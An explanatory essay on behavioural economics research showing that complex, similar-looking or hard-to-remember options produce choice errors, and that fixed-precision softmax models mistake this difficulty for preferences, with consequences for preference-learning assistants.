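Dissimilar options can be harder to compare, even though we usually think of similar things as hard to tell apart. A and B have similar parts, so a person can ignore most of what they share. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024) extends the idea to goods with several attributes and to payments at different dates.

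The table gives the change in the predicted error rate for some typical differences between problems, calculated from Enke and Shubatt's coefficients with the other features held constant.

| Difference between problems | Change in predicted error rate |
|---|---|
| Excess dissimilarity of 21 instead of 1.4 | +12 points |
| Average size of payouts $100 instead of $10 | +8 points |
| One gamble's probability is itself random | +8 points |
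| Neither gamble dominates the other | +7 points |
| Seven possible outcomes each instead of two | +4 points |
| Both gambles include a possible loss | +3 points |
| Averages $5 apart instead of $1 | −9 points |

So moving from the A and B pair to the A and C pair raises predicted errors slightly more than narrowing the gap in average payout from $5 to $1 does. On problems held back for testing, excess dissimilarity alone explained more than three times as much of the predictable variation in errors as closeness in average payout did. The full index predicted errors almost as well as a neural network trained on the same data, so it probably leaves out little that matters within this set of problems.

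### A million ordinary choices

Enke and Shubatt then applied the index to about a million choices in which people picked the gamble they wanted. Most of the choices came from a dataset of 10,423 problems that Joshua Peterson and colleagues published in 2021. Its participants answered each problem five times in a row. Enke and Shubatt added 500 problems of their own.

Two of the problems illustrate the pattern. In one, people chose between $25 for certain and a gamble that pays $18 with 99% probability and $33 otherwise. In the other, the choice was between $26 for certain and a gamble that pays $8 with 75% probability and $52 otherwise. The safe payment is about $7 better than the gamble's average in both cases, but only 9% of people took the first gamble, while 42% took the second. Fitting a softmax model to these rates, with average payout as value, gives a precision of about 0.34 per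 dollar for the first problem and 0.05 for the second. Enke and Shubatt chose these examples to make the point, but the full dataset shows the same tendency.

Their first measure of error was inconsistency, the share of people who did not give the same answer all five times. Across problems, it correlated with the index at 0.56, and it was 35 percentage points higher at very high complexity than at very low. Their second measure was the share of choices that went to the gamble with the lower average payoff, which rose by 39 percentage points over the same range. They also tested how well closeness in value explained errors, using values from prospect theory, a standard model that allows for loss aversion and distorted probabilities. Depending on the measure of error, the index explained 1.8 to 12.4 times as much of the variation in errors between problems as closeness in value did.

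This comparison favours the index in two ways. First, the index includes a term for closeness in expected value, which in ordinary choices stands for the value gap. Softmax already predicts the gap's effect on errors, so part of the index's success could belong to softmax. Enke and Shubatt controlled for the difference in average payout, and the index's correlation with inconsistency hardly changed, so closeness in average payout cannot account for much of it. The second advantage is harder to remove. Their prospect theory model uses one set of tastes for everyone, so it measures each person's value gap imprecisely and explains less than a more precise measure would. The figure of 12.4 is therefore probably too generous to the index.

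The share of people choosing the lower average can approach half because each person is unsure or because people have different tastes. Differences in taste don't affect inconsistency, which compares each person only with themselves. On Enke and Shubatt's fitted line, the share of people who are inconsistent rises from 28% at an index of zero to about 64% at an index of 0.5. If everyone at 0.5 were tossing a coin, 94% would change their answer at least once in five attempts. So many people there stick to one answer, even though choices split almost evenly. They may have a definite taste, follow a rule that always gives the same result, or remember what they chose a moment ago.

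### From average payouts to personal values

To apply the index to ordinary choices, Enke and Shubatt assume that the problems in which people make more errors about average payouts are also the ones in which they more often fail to choose what is best by their own values. The ranking of problems from easy to hard has to be the same for both tasks, but the tasks don't have to be equally hard, and people don't have to be neutral about risk.

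This is plausible because both tasks require combining probabilities with payouts. A cautious person who gives large prizes less weight still has to do something like the multiplication for gambles A and C. Enke and Shubatt also provide some indirect evidence. In their own choice problems, they measured cognitive uncertainty, a person's stated probability that their choice was not the best one for them. The average cognitive uncertainty for each problem had a correlation of 0.49 with the index and 0.62 with a second version of the index, built from how uncertain people felt in the average-payout task instead of how often they were wrong.

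But feeling unsure is different from being wrong, and the assumption can fail for some people. Someone who cares only about the worst possible outcome can rank many complicated gambles quickly by comparing one number from each. The index would rate those choices as hard even though this person finds them easy.

### Noise, dislike or a rule of thumb

There are at least three explanations for why people choose differently in complex problems, and a program that learns preferences should treat each one differently. If complexity adds noise to people's choices, the program should give hard choices less weight as evidence. If people dislike complex options, choosing the simple one is not a mistake, and the program should learn that dislike as one of their preferences. If people switch to a rule of thumb, such as avoiding the lowest possible payout, their errors will all be in the same direction,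 and more data would make the program more confident in a preference that comes from the rule.

Enke and Shubatt used 6,501 choices between a gamble and a safe payment to test whether people dislike complexity or choose more noisily because of it. If people dislike complexity, they should choose complex gambles less often, whether the gambles are good or bad. Noise should move choices towards an even split, so that people take good gambles less often and bad gambles more often. They found the second pattern, which was also clear in the average-payout task. In that task, the correlation between a gamble's complexity and how often people picked it was −0.42 when the gamble was the right answer, 0.46 when it was the wrong answer, and zero overall.

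Earlier experiments often found aversion to complexity, but many gave the complex gamble the higher average payout. Noise alone then lowers the share of people who choose the complex gamble, which an analyst can easily mistake for dislike of complexity. The same imbalance can make people look more averse to risk than they are. Enke and Shubatt leave open that some aversion to complexity is real, but claim that the noise is strong enough to hide it.

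This noise also isn't necessarily random, because people who are lost may rely on a hint. In a further experiment with 501 people, Enke and Shubatt told one group that economists had preferred the first gamble in 80% of the problems, and told another group 20%. The first 20 problems were the same for both groups. The hint shifted choices by 5.7 percentage points on average, and by more in complex problems, although the larger effect in complex problems was only marginally significant with the error-based index. A person who relies on a misleading hint can choose the worse option most of the time, and lower precision can't explain this, just as it couldn't for the walker in the maze.

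### Two outcomes against seven

Oberholzer, Olschewski and Scheibehenne (2023), in *Complexity aversion in risky choices and valuations*, found evidence for both noise in people's choices and a dislike of complexity. They compared gambles with two possible outcomes to gambles with seven, and matched each pair on average payout, spread and skewness (how lopsided the outcomes are).

In the first experiment, 108 students in Geneva estimated the average payout of each gamble and stated the lowest price at which they would sell it. On average, they valued the complex gambles at 97.7 and the simple ones at 98.2, a difference that could easily be chance. But their answers were noisier for the complex gambles, with prices 31% further from the true average payout and estimates 54% further. The students were also less confident in their estimates of the complex gambles but didn't ask a lower price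 for them, so the experiment found no sign that they disliked complexity.

The second experiment, with 272 people from across the United States, had different results. People with a middling score on a short reasoning test valued the complex gambles 2.7% less than the simple ones. The discount was larger for people with lower scores and disappeared for those with higher ones. When participants chose between a simple and a complex gamble, the complex one needed an average payout 7.4% higher to be equally attractive. Noise alone is unlikely to explain this, because the complex gamble had the higher average as often as the lower one. Some participants never chose a complex gamble, whereas only one person always did.

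Oberholzer and colleagues think people avoid complex gambles because they are reluctant to make an effort. A person who has to price a complex gamble can't avoid thinking about it, but a person choosing between two gambles can take the simple one and ignore the other. In the choice task, participants could see only one gamble at a time, so the researchers knew how long they looked at each. The aversion disappeared, or even reversed, in choices where people looked at the complex gamble about 3.5 times as long as the simple one, in proportion to their seven and two outcomes. How quickly people decided made no difference to the aversion. But the researchers acknowledge that people also look longer at things they already like, so the preference may have caused the extra attention.

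If effort is the cause, passing over a better complex gamble is still an error, as it was for the walker who didn't bother to study the maze. The person dislikes working out what the gamble is worth, but might be happy to own it.

The matching also doesn't rule out the third explanation. If a gamble with seven outcomes has the same average, spread and skewness as one with two, its worst outcome must be lower and its best outcome higher. Someone who always picks the gamble with the better worst outcome would therefore choose the simple gamble whenever the averages are equal, and would look averse to complexity even if they didn't care how many outcomes there are.

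### Evidence for rules of thumb

Georgalos and Nabil (2025), in *Testing Models of Complexity Aversion*, found that people seem to use this rule, among others. They reanalysed an experiment in which 80 people chose between pairs of gambles that differed in risk and complexity, with up to 27 outcomes per gamble. For each person, they fitted models in which the person switches among two to five rules from a list of ten. They compared these with three models in which people combine probabilities and payouts and can also be averse to complexity.

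The rule-based models gave the best fit for 51% of the participants. When the researchers used one part of the data to predict another, these models did best for 70% of participants in one test and 78% in another. The counts for the 70% test add up to 84 people instead of 80, so the 78% figure is more reliable. The most common rules were to pick the gamble with the highest minimum payout, to pick the one whose worst outcome is least likely, and to compare minimum payouts first and consider probabilities only if the minimums are close. Rules that require calculating an average were among the least common.

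These results favour rules of thumb over a dislike of complexity, but they give little help in deciding between rules of thumb and noise, because each of the competing models had a fixed precision for each person and none allowed noise to increase with complexity. The rules-of-thumb approach also has a lot of freedom to fit, since the ten rules gave 627 possible sets for each person, although the prediction tests partly guard against this. The two gambles in every pair had the same average payout, so neither was correct by that standard, and we can't tell from the data whether the rules led people into errors.

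Georgalos and Nabil report two other findings that bear on the dispute. When Peter Moffatt and colleagues first analysed the same experiment, they classed 50% of participants as averse to complexity, 33% as neutral and 17% as attracted to it, and the average participant was almost neutral by the end. That change fits a lack of practice better than a settled dislike, which should not fade within one session. More recently, Gonzalo Arrieta and Kirby Nielsen found that people facing gambles with more outcomes were more likely to follow a procedure they could describe step by step, and that this made their choices more consistent. If complexity only added noise, it should make choices less consistent.

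*A Random Rule Model* (2026) also supports the view that people switch rules. It describes choices between gambles as a changing mixture of simple rules. As the trade-off between two gambles becomes harder, rules that ignore some of the information or depend on whatever stands out get more weight in the fitted mixture. But these weights come from fitting a model, and nobody observed the participants using the rules.

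Some of the disagreement may arise because studies measure complexity differently. Oberholzer and colleagues define it by the number of outcomes, as do Georgalos and Nabil, but that number predicts errors fairly weakly in Enke and Shubatt's data. Principi (2026), in *A distance-based theory of lottery complexity*, proposes measuring a gamble's complexity by its average distance from the nearest certain payment. By this measure, a gamble with seven outcomes between $97 and $103 is simple, because "about $100" describes it well, while an even chance of $0 or $200 is complex. Researchers also disagree about whether complexity puts people off. Corgnet and Hernán-González (2023), in *On the Appeal of Complexity*, argue that it can attract them, because a gamble with many different outcomes gives them more uncertainty to see resolved.

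### Complexity as unproductive thinking

Gabaix and Graeber (2024), in *The Complexity of Economic Decisions*, offer a theory in which noise and simplified thinking have the same source. They treat a decision as the product of mental effort, much as economists treat a car as the product of labour and steel. A problem is complex if a given amount of effort produces little improvement over not thinking at all. In their basic version, effort L achieves a share Q of the possible improvement, where

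Q = (L / C)^(1 − α), up to a maximum of 1

C is the complexity of the problem, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the returns to effort diminish. C depends on the complexity and importance of each part of the problem. A part's importance is the share of the variation in the best decision that depends on it. People divide their effort among the parts and put more into the important ones.

Suppose a problem has two parts that each have a complexity of 1, and α is 0.75. If the parts are equally important, the formula gives C = 2. If one part has 90% of the importance, C is about 1.3, because a person can concentrate on that part and lose little. One unit of effort then achieves about 94% of the possible improvement, compared with 84% when the parts are equally important. This fits the results for gambles. A 99% chance of $18 has one part that matters, so a person who ignores the other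 part will still choose well.

In this theory, people make larger errors in complex problems and respond less to changes in what is at stake, as Enke and Shubatt found. Under other settings of the theory, people ignore the less important parts of a problem altogether, which would look to an observer like a rule of thumb. So noise and rules of thumb are not necessarily competing explanations, and the same person could show both.

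Gabaix and Graeber tested the theory with decisions about spending over time. Participants took longer on problems that the theory classes as more complex, made larger errors and judged the problems harder. This supports the general account, but they did not test it on gambles. The theory also treats a choice as more complex when several options are about equally tempting, and softmax already predicts more errors when the value gap is small. An analyst who used this notion of complexity to adjust for difficulty would still have to separate difficulty from the effect of a small value gap.

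## Options that are hard to perceive or remember

Some options are hard to tell apart because they look alike. If an experimenter pays people according to a visible feature of the options, such as the length of a line, options that look alike are also worth nearly the same. A softmax rule based on the pay therefore predicts people's choices well in such a task.

### Choosing the longest line

Duffy and Smith (2020), in *An economist and a psychologist form a line*, paid 112 people according to the length of the lines they selected. Each person played 100 rounds, choosing from two to six grey lines in each. People could see only one line at a time, by clicking on its letter, but could go back and forth as often as they liked for up to 60 seconds. The second-longest line was 31 pixels (about 1.4 cm) shorter than the longest in easy rounds, 11 pixels shorter in medium rounds and one pixel shorter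 in hard rounds. Each pixel was worth about 2.5 cents if a random draw picked that round for payment.

People missed the longest line in 3.6% of easy rounds, 25% of medium rounds and 61.5% of hard ones. In rounds with only two lines, the best-fitting softmax had a precision of 0.126 per pixel. The table compares the error rates implied by this softmax with the actual ones.

| Difference in length | Pay lost by a mistake | Errors under softmax | Actual errors |
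|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 2.5 cents | 47% | 46% |
| 11 pixels | 27 cents | 20% | 17% |
| 31 pixels | 76 cents | 2% | 3% |

Softmax also implies that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available, a property called independence from irrelevant alternatives. In medium rounds, people chose the longest line between 4.3 and 5.7 times as often as the second longest, with no trend as the number of lines rose from two to six. In hard rounds, the ratio stayed between 1.16 and 1.24. It varied more in easy rounds, from 22 to 64, but people chose the second-longest line so rarely in those rounds that a few errors change the ratio a lot.

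Duffy and Smith also compared softmax, which results from adding Gumbel noise to each perceived length, with a model that adds normal noise instead. Softmax fitted better in all 15 comparisons, which covered five different numbers of lines and three assumptions about how perceived length depends on true length. Gumbel noise makes large misjudgements more common than normal noise does, so it accounts better for the occasional error in an easy round.

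But these fits use one precision for all 112 people. Pooling people with sharp and poor eyesight also produces more large errors than a single normal curve predicts, and so do lapses of attention. The result supports softmax as a summary of the group's choices, but it is weaker evidence about the noise in any one person's perception.

### When the pay gap stays the same

In this task, people lose less money by confusing two lines when the lines are more alike. Softmax predicts the drop in errors from 46% to 3% as the lines become less alike because the mistake costs more, while a theory of eyesight predicts the same drop because the difference is easier to see. Paying ten times as much per pixel would help to separate the two explanations. Errors between lines one pixel apart should fall from 46% to about 22% if only the money matters, but hardly change if only eyesight matters.

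Two of Duffy and Smith's other results come closer to separating them. In one, an extra pixel earned the same on a long line as on a short one, but people found the longest line in 76% of rounds when it measured 7.4 cm and in only 64% when it measured 14.1 cm. This fits a long-standing finding in psychology that the smallest difference people can notice grows in proportion to the size of what they are looking at. The drop doesn't seem to come from people making less effort because they were going to earn more anyway when all the lines were long. They took more time over these rounds and clicked on the lines slightly more often, which suggests that they were trying at least as hard.

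The other result concerns memory. Participants had to compare the line on the screen with lines they could no longer see. Duffy and Smith suggest that participants tended to view the lines in alphabetical order. For each extra letter between the longest line and the last one, the odds of choosing the longest line were about 14% lower. A softmax over pay can't explain this, because a line's letter has no effect on what it pays. Fading memory can explain it, although a habit of choosing whichever line came last would have a similar effect.

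The time since a person last looked at the longest line is a stronger but less reliable sign of forgetting. With each extra second, the odds of choosing that line fell by more than half. But people may look back at a line because they are about to choose it, so the recent viewing could be a result of the decision. Duffy and Smith kept this caution in their 2025 revision. Never looking at the longest line explains only about 1% of the errors.

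### Deriving softmax from the cost of attention

Higher pay per pixel might also make people look more carefully. The economic theory of rational inattention assumes that people attend to a decision only as much as is worth the effort. The theory also provides the best theoretical defence of softmax. In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), Matějka and McKay showed that under one widely used measure of this effort, the optimal choice probabilities have a softmax form.

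In their model, a person doesn't know what each option is worth, but knows how likely each of several possible states is, where a state specifies the value of every option. Before choosing, they can investigate in any way they like, but the model subtracts λ from their payoff for each unit by which the investigation reduces, on average, the entropy, or spread, of their beliefs about the state. Economists call this a Shannon cost, after the founder of information theory.

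A person who investigates efficiently doesn't pay for distinctions that make no difference to the choice. If two findings would both lead them to take the train, they have no reason to tell those findings apart. All they need to learn is which option to take, so the cost depends only on their choice probabilities:

cost = λ × average over states of [sum over options i of P(i) × log(P(i) / p(i))]

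P(i) is the probability of choosing option i in a particular state, and p(i) is the average of that probability over all states. If someone chooses with the same probabilities in every state, P(i) always equals p(i) and the penalty is zero.

The person wants the highest average value after subtracting this cost. In any given state, they gain by choosing the better options more often, but the cost rises as P(i) moves away from its average. At the best balance, they can't gain by shifting probability from one option to another. This requires the quantity

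value of i − λ × log(P(i) / p(i))

to be the same for every option they might choose. Solving for P(i), and making the probabilities add up to one, gives

P(i) = p(i) × exp(value of i / λ) / sum over all options j of p(j) × exp(value of j / λ)

If the options seem the same before the person investigates, all the p(i) are equal and cancel out. This leaves the ordinary softmax rule with precision β = 1/λ, where λ is the effort required per unit of information. Mistakes are then a sensible way to save attention.

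When the options don't seem the same beforehand, the prior choice probabilities p(i) matter a great deal. Suppose a new restaurant is 2 units of value better than a person's usual one about one time in five, and 2 units worse otherwise. With λ = 1, p(i) is 0.1 for the new restaurant. The person then makes a mistake 1.5% of the time when the usual restaurant is better and 55% of the time when the new one is. The ordinary softmax gives 12% in both cases. Fitting the softmax to these choices would make the usual restaurant appear 2.2 units better than it is, because the person expects it to be better and doesn't always check.

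The derivation also doesn't guarantee the same precision for every decision. Matějka and McKay note that the formula still holds if each additional unit of information costs more than the one before, as long as λ is replaced by the cost of the last unit acquired. That cost can differ between decisions, in which case β differs too.

### The assumption about equally easy states

Entropy depends on how likely the states are, but not on what they look like. If two states are equally likely, the model deducts λ × log 2 from a person's payoff for learning for certain which one is true. The deduction is the same for telling a completely red screen from a completely blue one as for telling a screen with 51 red balls from a screen with 49. Matějka and McKay justify the measure by imagining that the person asks a series of yes-or-no questions, with the same deduction for each. This makes sense for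 someone searching a database, where "are there more than 50 red balls?" is a single question. But a person looking at the screen can answer it much more easily when there are 90 red balls than when there are 51.

The formula therefore gives the same choice probabilities in any two states where the options have the same values, even if one state is much harder to recognise. The theory accounts for the effort of thinking, but it leaves out difficulty in the sense used here.

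This limitation comes from how the information cost is measured, and other measures lead to other choice rules. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo et al., 2020) shows that, for given prior beliefs, a suitable information cost can produce any model that adds random shocks to the options' values, of which softmax is only one. The argument for softmax therefore depends on how well measuring attention by entropy can be justified.

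### Counting red and blue balls

Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, tested the theory by showing students screens of 100 red and blue balls. Payoffs depended on the number of red balls, and participants knew in advance how likely each number was. They had no time limit, so anyone willing to count could find the right answer, and a few did.

Dean and Neligh's first experiment tested whether people pay more attention when attention is more useful. Participants saw either 49 or 51 red balls. Option A always paid 50 points, with each point giving a 1% chance of winning $20. Option B paid slightly more than A if there were 51 red balls and clearly less if there were 49. With only these two options, there was little reason to count. Dean and Neligh then added option C, which paid 100 points if there were 49 red balls and nothing if there were 51. This made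 counting worthwhile, and people who counted 51 could then choose B.

When there were 51 red balls, adding C raised B's share of choices from 28% to 56%. A fixed-precision softmax cannot produce this increase, because a new option can only take probability away from the existing ones. The experiment had only 28 participants, but rational inattention predicts the effect.

Another experiment, with 54 people, supports the idea that errors depend on prior beliefs. Participants saw 47 or 53 red balls and earned $10 for choosing the option that matched. As the chance of 47 balls rose from 50% to 85%, the error rate on screens with 53 balls rose from 29% to 51%. These screens were no harder to read and a mistake still cost $10, but people had less reason to expect 53 balls.

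In the experiment on equally easy states, 23 participants judged whether a screen had more than 50 red balls. They earned $10 for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. The number of red balls ranged from 47 to 54 in one version and from 41 to 60 in the widest, and every number within a version was equally likely. A mistake cost $10 whether there were 51 red balls or 60, so the Shannon cost and a fixed-precision softmax both predict the same accuracy in the two cases.

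People made more mistakes when the number of balls was close to 50. Accuracy improved by about 3 percentage points for each ball further from 50. All the data came from one session with a small group, but the design is unusually clean because it changes only how easy the screen is to judge and keeps the reward, the two options and the prior probabilities fixed.

Dean and Neligh also ran the reverse experiment, varying the reward while keeping the screens equally hard. The 52 participants had to tell whether a screen showed 49 or 51 red balls, and a correct answer added 5, 40, 70 or 95 percentage points to their chance of winning $40. Accuracy rose only from 67% at the lowest reward to 75% at the highest. Under softmax, someone who is right 67% of the time for 5 points should almost always be right for 95. To fit both accuracies, the precision per point would have to be about 12 times higher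 at the lowest reward than at the highest.

Dean and Neligh found the same weak response within individuals, so combining people who find it easier or harder to concentrate can explain at most part of it. In 66 of 221 comparisons between two reward levels, a person's accuracy improved significantly less than the Shannon cost predicts, and in only 8 did it improve significantly more. This suggests that paying more per pixel for the lines would have reduced errors by much less than softmax predicts. The line experiment fits softmax well partly because larger differences in length are both easier to see and worth more. In the version published in 2023, Dean and Neligh also conclude that people's choices don't fit a cost proportional to Shannon entropy.

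### Costs that depend on how alike things look

Economists can repair the theory by assuming that similar states are harder to tell apart. Benjamin Hébert and Michael Woodford do this by grouping the states into overlapping neighbourhoods. In the version Dean and Neligh tested, one large neighbourhood contains every number of red balls, and each pair of adjacent numbers also forms a small neighbourhood. The model counts the effort of distinguishing states separately for each neighbourhood. Telling 50 balls from 51 therefore takes extra effort, because these two states share a small neighbourhood as well as the large one.

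This changes the best way to choose. With a Shannon cost, the chance of answering "more than 50" jumps between 50 and 51 and is flat on either side. Neighbourhood costs penalise a large jump between adjacent numbers, so the person does better if the chance rises gradually, which produces more errors near 50 and fewer further away.

Dean and Neligh compared the models using the Akaike information criterion, a score that penalises extra parameters and is lower for better models. For the experiment on equally easy states, the score was 479 with the Shannon cost and 313 with neighbourhood costs. When they fitted each person separately, a neighbourhood model did best for 73% of participants.

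But neighbourhoods don't explain why people responded so little to higher rewards. When Dean and Neligh fitted the data from this experiment and the reward experiment together, adding neighbourhoods improved the score only from 1,681 to 1,675. Also replacing Shannon entropy with a more flexible measure of uncertainty improved it to 624. The data therefore support changing the theory to account for both how alike the states look and how strongly attention responds to incentives.

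Luciano Pomatto, Philipp Strack and Omer Tamuz reach a similar result from assumptions about how the costs of information add up. For example, they assume that two independent pieces of evidence together cost the sum of what each costs alone. Their cost formula has a term for each pair of states, which measures how strongly the evidence distinguishes them, and each term has its own weight. For a quantity such as length or number, they propose a weight inversely proportional to the square of the distance between the states. Distinguishing 50 from 51 then costs 100 times as much as distinguishing 50 from 60 equally well.

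Both repairs keep the idea that people make mistakes to save attention. But the options' values and the person's expectations are no longer enough to predict how often that person will choose wrongly. A program that infers preferences would also need to know how similar the possibilities look to them.

### Keeping several answers in mind

Memory can make a choice hard even when the options look completely different. Anne Collins and Michael Frank showed this in 2012 with a task in which people learned by trial and error which of three buttons was correct for each picture. The pictures appeared one at a time, in sets of two to six. People chose less accurately when the set was larger, even after seeing each picture the same number of times.

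Standard models of learning leave out this effect. They assume that a person keeps an estimate of how good each button is for each picture, and updates it after every attempt:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

The learning rate α sets how much each result changes the estimate, and a softmax rule turns the estimates into choices. The model doesn't include the number of other pictures, so it predicts the same accuracy after the same number of attempts at each picture, however many pictures there are.

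A made-up example shows how such a model can make poor memory look like slow learning. Suppose a person can remember the correct buttons for three pictures at a time and guesses for the rest. With two pictures, they are right about 98% of the time. With six, they remember the answer half the time and guess correctly in a third of the other cases, so they are right 67% of the time. Fitting the standard model to their choices after one success with each picture, with estimates that start at 0, a reward of 1 and β = 8, gives a learning rate of 0.57 for two pictures and 0.17 for six. The estimated rate is lower with six pictures only because the person can't remember them all.

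Collins and colleagues found in 2014 that this can change conclusions about real groups of people. Participants with schizophrenia did worse on the same kind of task than a comparison group. A model without memory would make this look like slower learning from rewards. When the researchers used a model that combined slow learning with limited short-term memory, differences in memory accounted for the whole deficit.

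### Choosing from memory

Errors of memory can still follow a pattern similar to softmax. *Selective Memory Equilibrium* (2025) models people who choose based on the experiences they happen to recall, which makes their choices random. Under certain conditions, people choosing between two options pick the better one more often, and they make mistakes less often when they would lose more by them. If outcomes are normally distributed, the theory leads to a probit model, which resembles softmax but has normal noise.

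But the amount of noise should depend on how much a person remembers. Suppose one restaurant's meals are better than another's by 1 unit on average, and meal quality at each varies between visits with a standard deviation of 1 unit. A diner who remembers one random visit to each and picks the one with the better meal will choose the worse restaurant 24% of the time. If they remember four visits to each and compare the averages, this falls to 8%. The difference in average quality is the same in both cases, so one fixed precision can't describe both decisions.

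Forgetting can also bias choices. In a 2015 experiment by Sebastian Gluth and colleagues, people learned where different snacks belonged on a screen, then chose between two places while the snacks were hidden. They favoured the snacks they remembered better, even when they found those snacks relatively unattractive.

Gluth and other colleagues have since found this bias again and studied its causes. Experiments published in 2018 suggest that people think they would have remembered a snack if they had liked it, so they assume that a forgotten one is probably worse. In experiments published in 2020, people again favoured remembered options when the choices were pleasant, but favoured forgotten ones when the choices were unpleasant. The researchers compare this to how people tend to prefer a certain outcome to a gamble when they stand to gain, but prefer the gamble when they stand to lose.

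Lower precision can't explain why someone would usually pick a remembered snack over a forgotten one they like more, just as it couldn't explain the walker in the maze. The choice may be reasonable given what the person can recall, but it is still an error by their own tastes. Showing them both snacks would probably change their choice, even though they would like each snack as much as before.

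## How a softmax fit mistakes difficulty for preference

A record of choices usually shows what a person picked and what else was on offer, but not how hard it was to decide. Suppose someone picks the better option less often when it is complex or far away. A program that fits a fixed-precision softmax to the record can only explain this by giving complex or distant options a lower value. The argument that this creates false preferences has three premises:

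1. A softmax with the same β for every decision can explain a change in choice rates only by a change in value.
2. Difficulty tends to go with some feature of the options, such as complexity, delay or distance.
3. In the observed decisions, options with this feature are mostly better than the alternative or mostly worse, so the effect of difficulty doesn't cancel out.

If all three premises are true, the fit gives the feature a value that it doesn't have for the person choosing. The premise about β follows from the softmax formula. With β = 1, for example, an error rate of 38% always implies a value gap of 0.5, however hard the decision was. Whether the other two premises hold depends on the data.

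### A false dislike of complexity

Suppose a person cares only about average payouts and chooses many times between a safe payment and a gamble that pays 2 more on average. The person's precision is 1 when the gamble is simple and 0.25 when it is complex, so they take 88% of the simple gambles and 62% of the complex ones.

An analyst fits a softmax with β = 1 to all the choices and includes a term for complexity. At that precision, choosing the complex gambles 62% of the time implies they are worth only 0.5 more than the safe payment. They actually pay 2 more, so the complexity term absorbs the difference of 1.5 and appears as a dislike of complexity.

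If every gamble instead pays 2 less than the safe payment, the person wrongly takes 12% of the simple gambles and 38% of the complex ones. The complex gambles appear only 0.5 worse than the safe payment, so the fit yields an estimated liking for complexity worth 1.5, even though the person's tastes and precision haven't changed.

More generally, suppose that the true gap is g and that precision in hard decisions is a fraction h of precision in easy ones. The fit then estimates a gap of h × g in the hard decisions and assigns the feature that marks them a value of −(1 − h) × g. Difficulty therefore makes a feature of good options look unattractive and a feature of bad options look attractive, and this false preference grows with the true gap.

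Whether random errors average out over many choices depends on the mix of decisions. The table shows this for gambles that pay either 2 more or 2 less than the safe payment, with β still set to 1.

| Share of gambles that pay 2 more | Estimated value of complexity |
|---|---|
| 100% | −1.5 |
| 75% | −1.0 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 25% | +1.0 |
| 0% | +1.5 |

The errors cancel only when there are equal numbers of both kinds. Collecting more data from an unbalanced mix makes the analyst more confident in the wrong answer. If all the gambles pay 2 more, 100 choices about complex gambles give a 95% confidence interval for the dislike of roughly 1.1 to 1.9. With 10,000 choices, the interval shrinks to 1.46 to 1.54.

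### An assistant that acts on the estimate

Suppose an assistant uses these estimates to choose for the person, and one option is a complex gamble that pays 1 more than the safe payment. If the assistant learned from gambles that paid 2 more, it subtracts 1.5 for complexity and turns the gamble down. If it learned from gambles that paid 2 less, it adds 1.5 and accepts the gamble, but it also accepts complex gambles that pay 1 less than the safe payment. An assistant that learned from equal numbers of both makes the right choice in each case.

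The person would do better without either of the first two assistants. Choosing alone, they would take 56% of the complex gambles that pay 1 more and 44% of those that pay 1 less. Each of these assistants always picks the option with the higher estimated value, so it always makes an error that the person makes only some of the time.

Testing the assistant on decisions like the ones it learned from wouldn't reveal the problem. The assistant would accept a complex gamble that pays 2 more on average than the safe payment, because it would still estimate the gamble's value as 0.5 higher. It goes wrong only when the gamble's advantage is smaller than the dislike it wrongly inferred. It would also steer the person away from complex gambles instead of working out the averages for them, which is the help they need.

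### Fitting β instead of fixing it

Estimating β from the data often doesn't solve the problem. When every gamble pays 2 more, the analyst has two choice rates to explain and two numbers to estimate. A precision of 1 and a dislike worth 1.5 reproduce the rates of 88% and 62% exactly, so the analyst sees no sign of a problem.

Varying the gaps reduces the false preference only a little. Suppose half of the gambles pay 1 more than the safe payment and half pay 3 more, with equal numbers of simple and complex gambles at each gap. The best joint fit has a precision β of about 0.73 and a dislike of complexity worth about 1.2. The fit now attributes part of the extra noise to a lower β.

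If the model has no term for complexity, the fitted model can't include a dislike of it. As with the cash and the envelopes, the fitted precision then falls between the true precisions, so the predictions are wrong, but not because of a false preference. A false preference can still appear if the model includes another feature that complex gambles tend to have.

Enke and Shubatt found the same kind of misprediction in real choices. They estimated prospect theory's taste parameters jointly with a single precision for all problems. The model underestimated how often people chose the option it rated higher when problems were simple, and overestimated it when they were complex.

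### Risk aversion that depends on the gambles

Most models of choices between gambles include a term for risk, and risky gambles are often harder to evaluate. Even in Enke and Shubatt's average-payout task, where tastes for risk played no part, error rates correlated at about 0.42 with the gambles' variance. People's choices about high-variance gambles are therefore likely to be noisier, and a fixed-precision model can wrongly attribute that extra noise to an attitude to risk.

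To measure the effect, Enke and Shubatt used 2,678 ordinary choice problems that included a safe payment and no losses. They fitted a standard model in which a payout of x is worth x to the power α. A person is risk-neutral if α is 1, risk-averse if it is lower, and risk-seeking if it is higher.

The estimate of α was 0.77 in problems where the gamble had the higher average payout and 1.04 in problems where it had the lower one. A coin flip that pays $20 or nothing would be worth $8.13 to someone with an α of 0.77 and $10.27 to someone with an α of 1.04. An assistant that learned from the first set of problems would sell the coin flip for $9, while one that learned from the second set would refuse.

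These estimates move in the direction the worked example predicts, but their midpoint is about 0.9 rather than 1. This leaves room for some real risk aversion, although the two sets of problems may differ in other ways. As with complexity, Enke and Shubatt do not deny that a true aversion may exist.

Noise seems to explain the reversal better than prospect theory does. Under prospect theory, people tend to be cautious about gains but take risks to avoid losses, which could produce the same reversal if they treat the safe payment as a reference point and see lower payouts as losses. But Enke and Shubatt found a very similar pattern when both options were gambles and there was no safe payment to compare with. The fitted precision was also more than twice as high in low-variance problems as in high-variance ones, which suggests noise.

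In most experiments of this kind, the gamble's average payout is at least as high as the safe payment. Enke and Shubatt therefore suspect that published estimates of risk aversion over small sums are too high. Noise may also contribute to the well-known finding that people become more averse to risk as payouts grow. In Enke and Shubatt's data, larger payouts moved choices closer to an even split, so risk aversion seemed to rise with payouts when gambles were attractive and to fall when they were unattractive.

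### Cognitive ability and the design of choice lists

A similar mistake can happen when precision differs between people instead of between decisions. Several experiments had found that people who score lower on cognitive tests are more averse to risk. *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability* (Andersson, Holm and colleagues, 2016) showed that changing the choices people face can reverse this finding.

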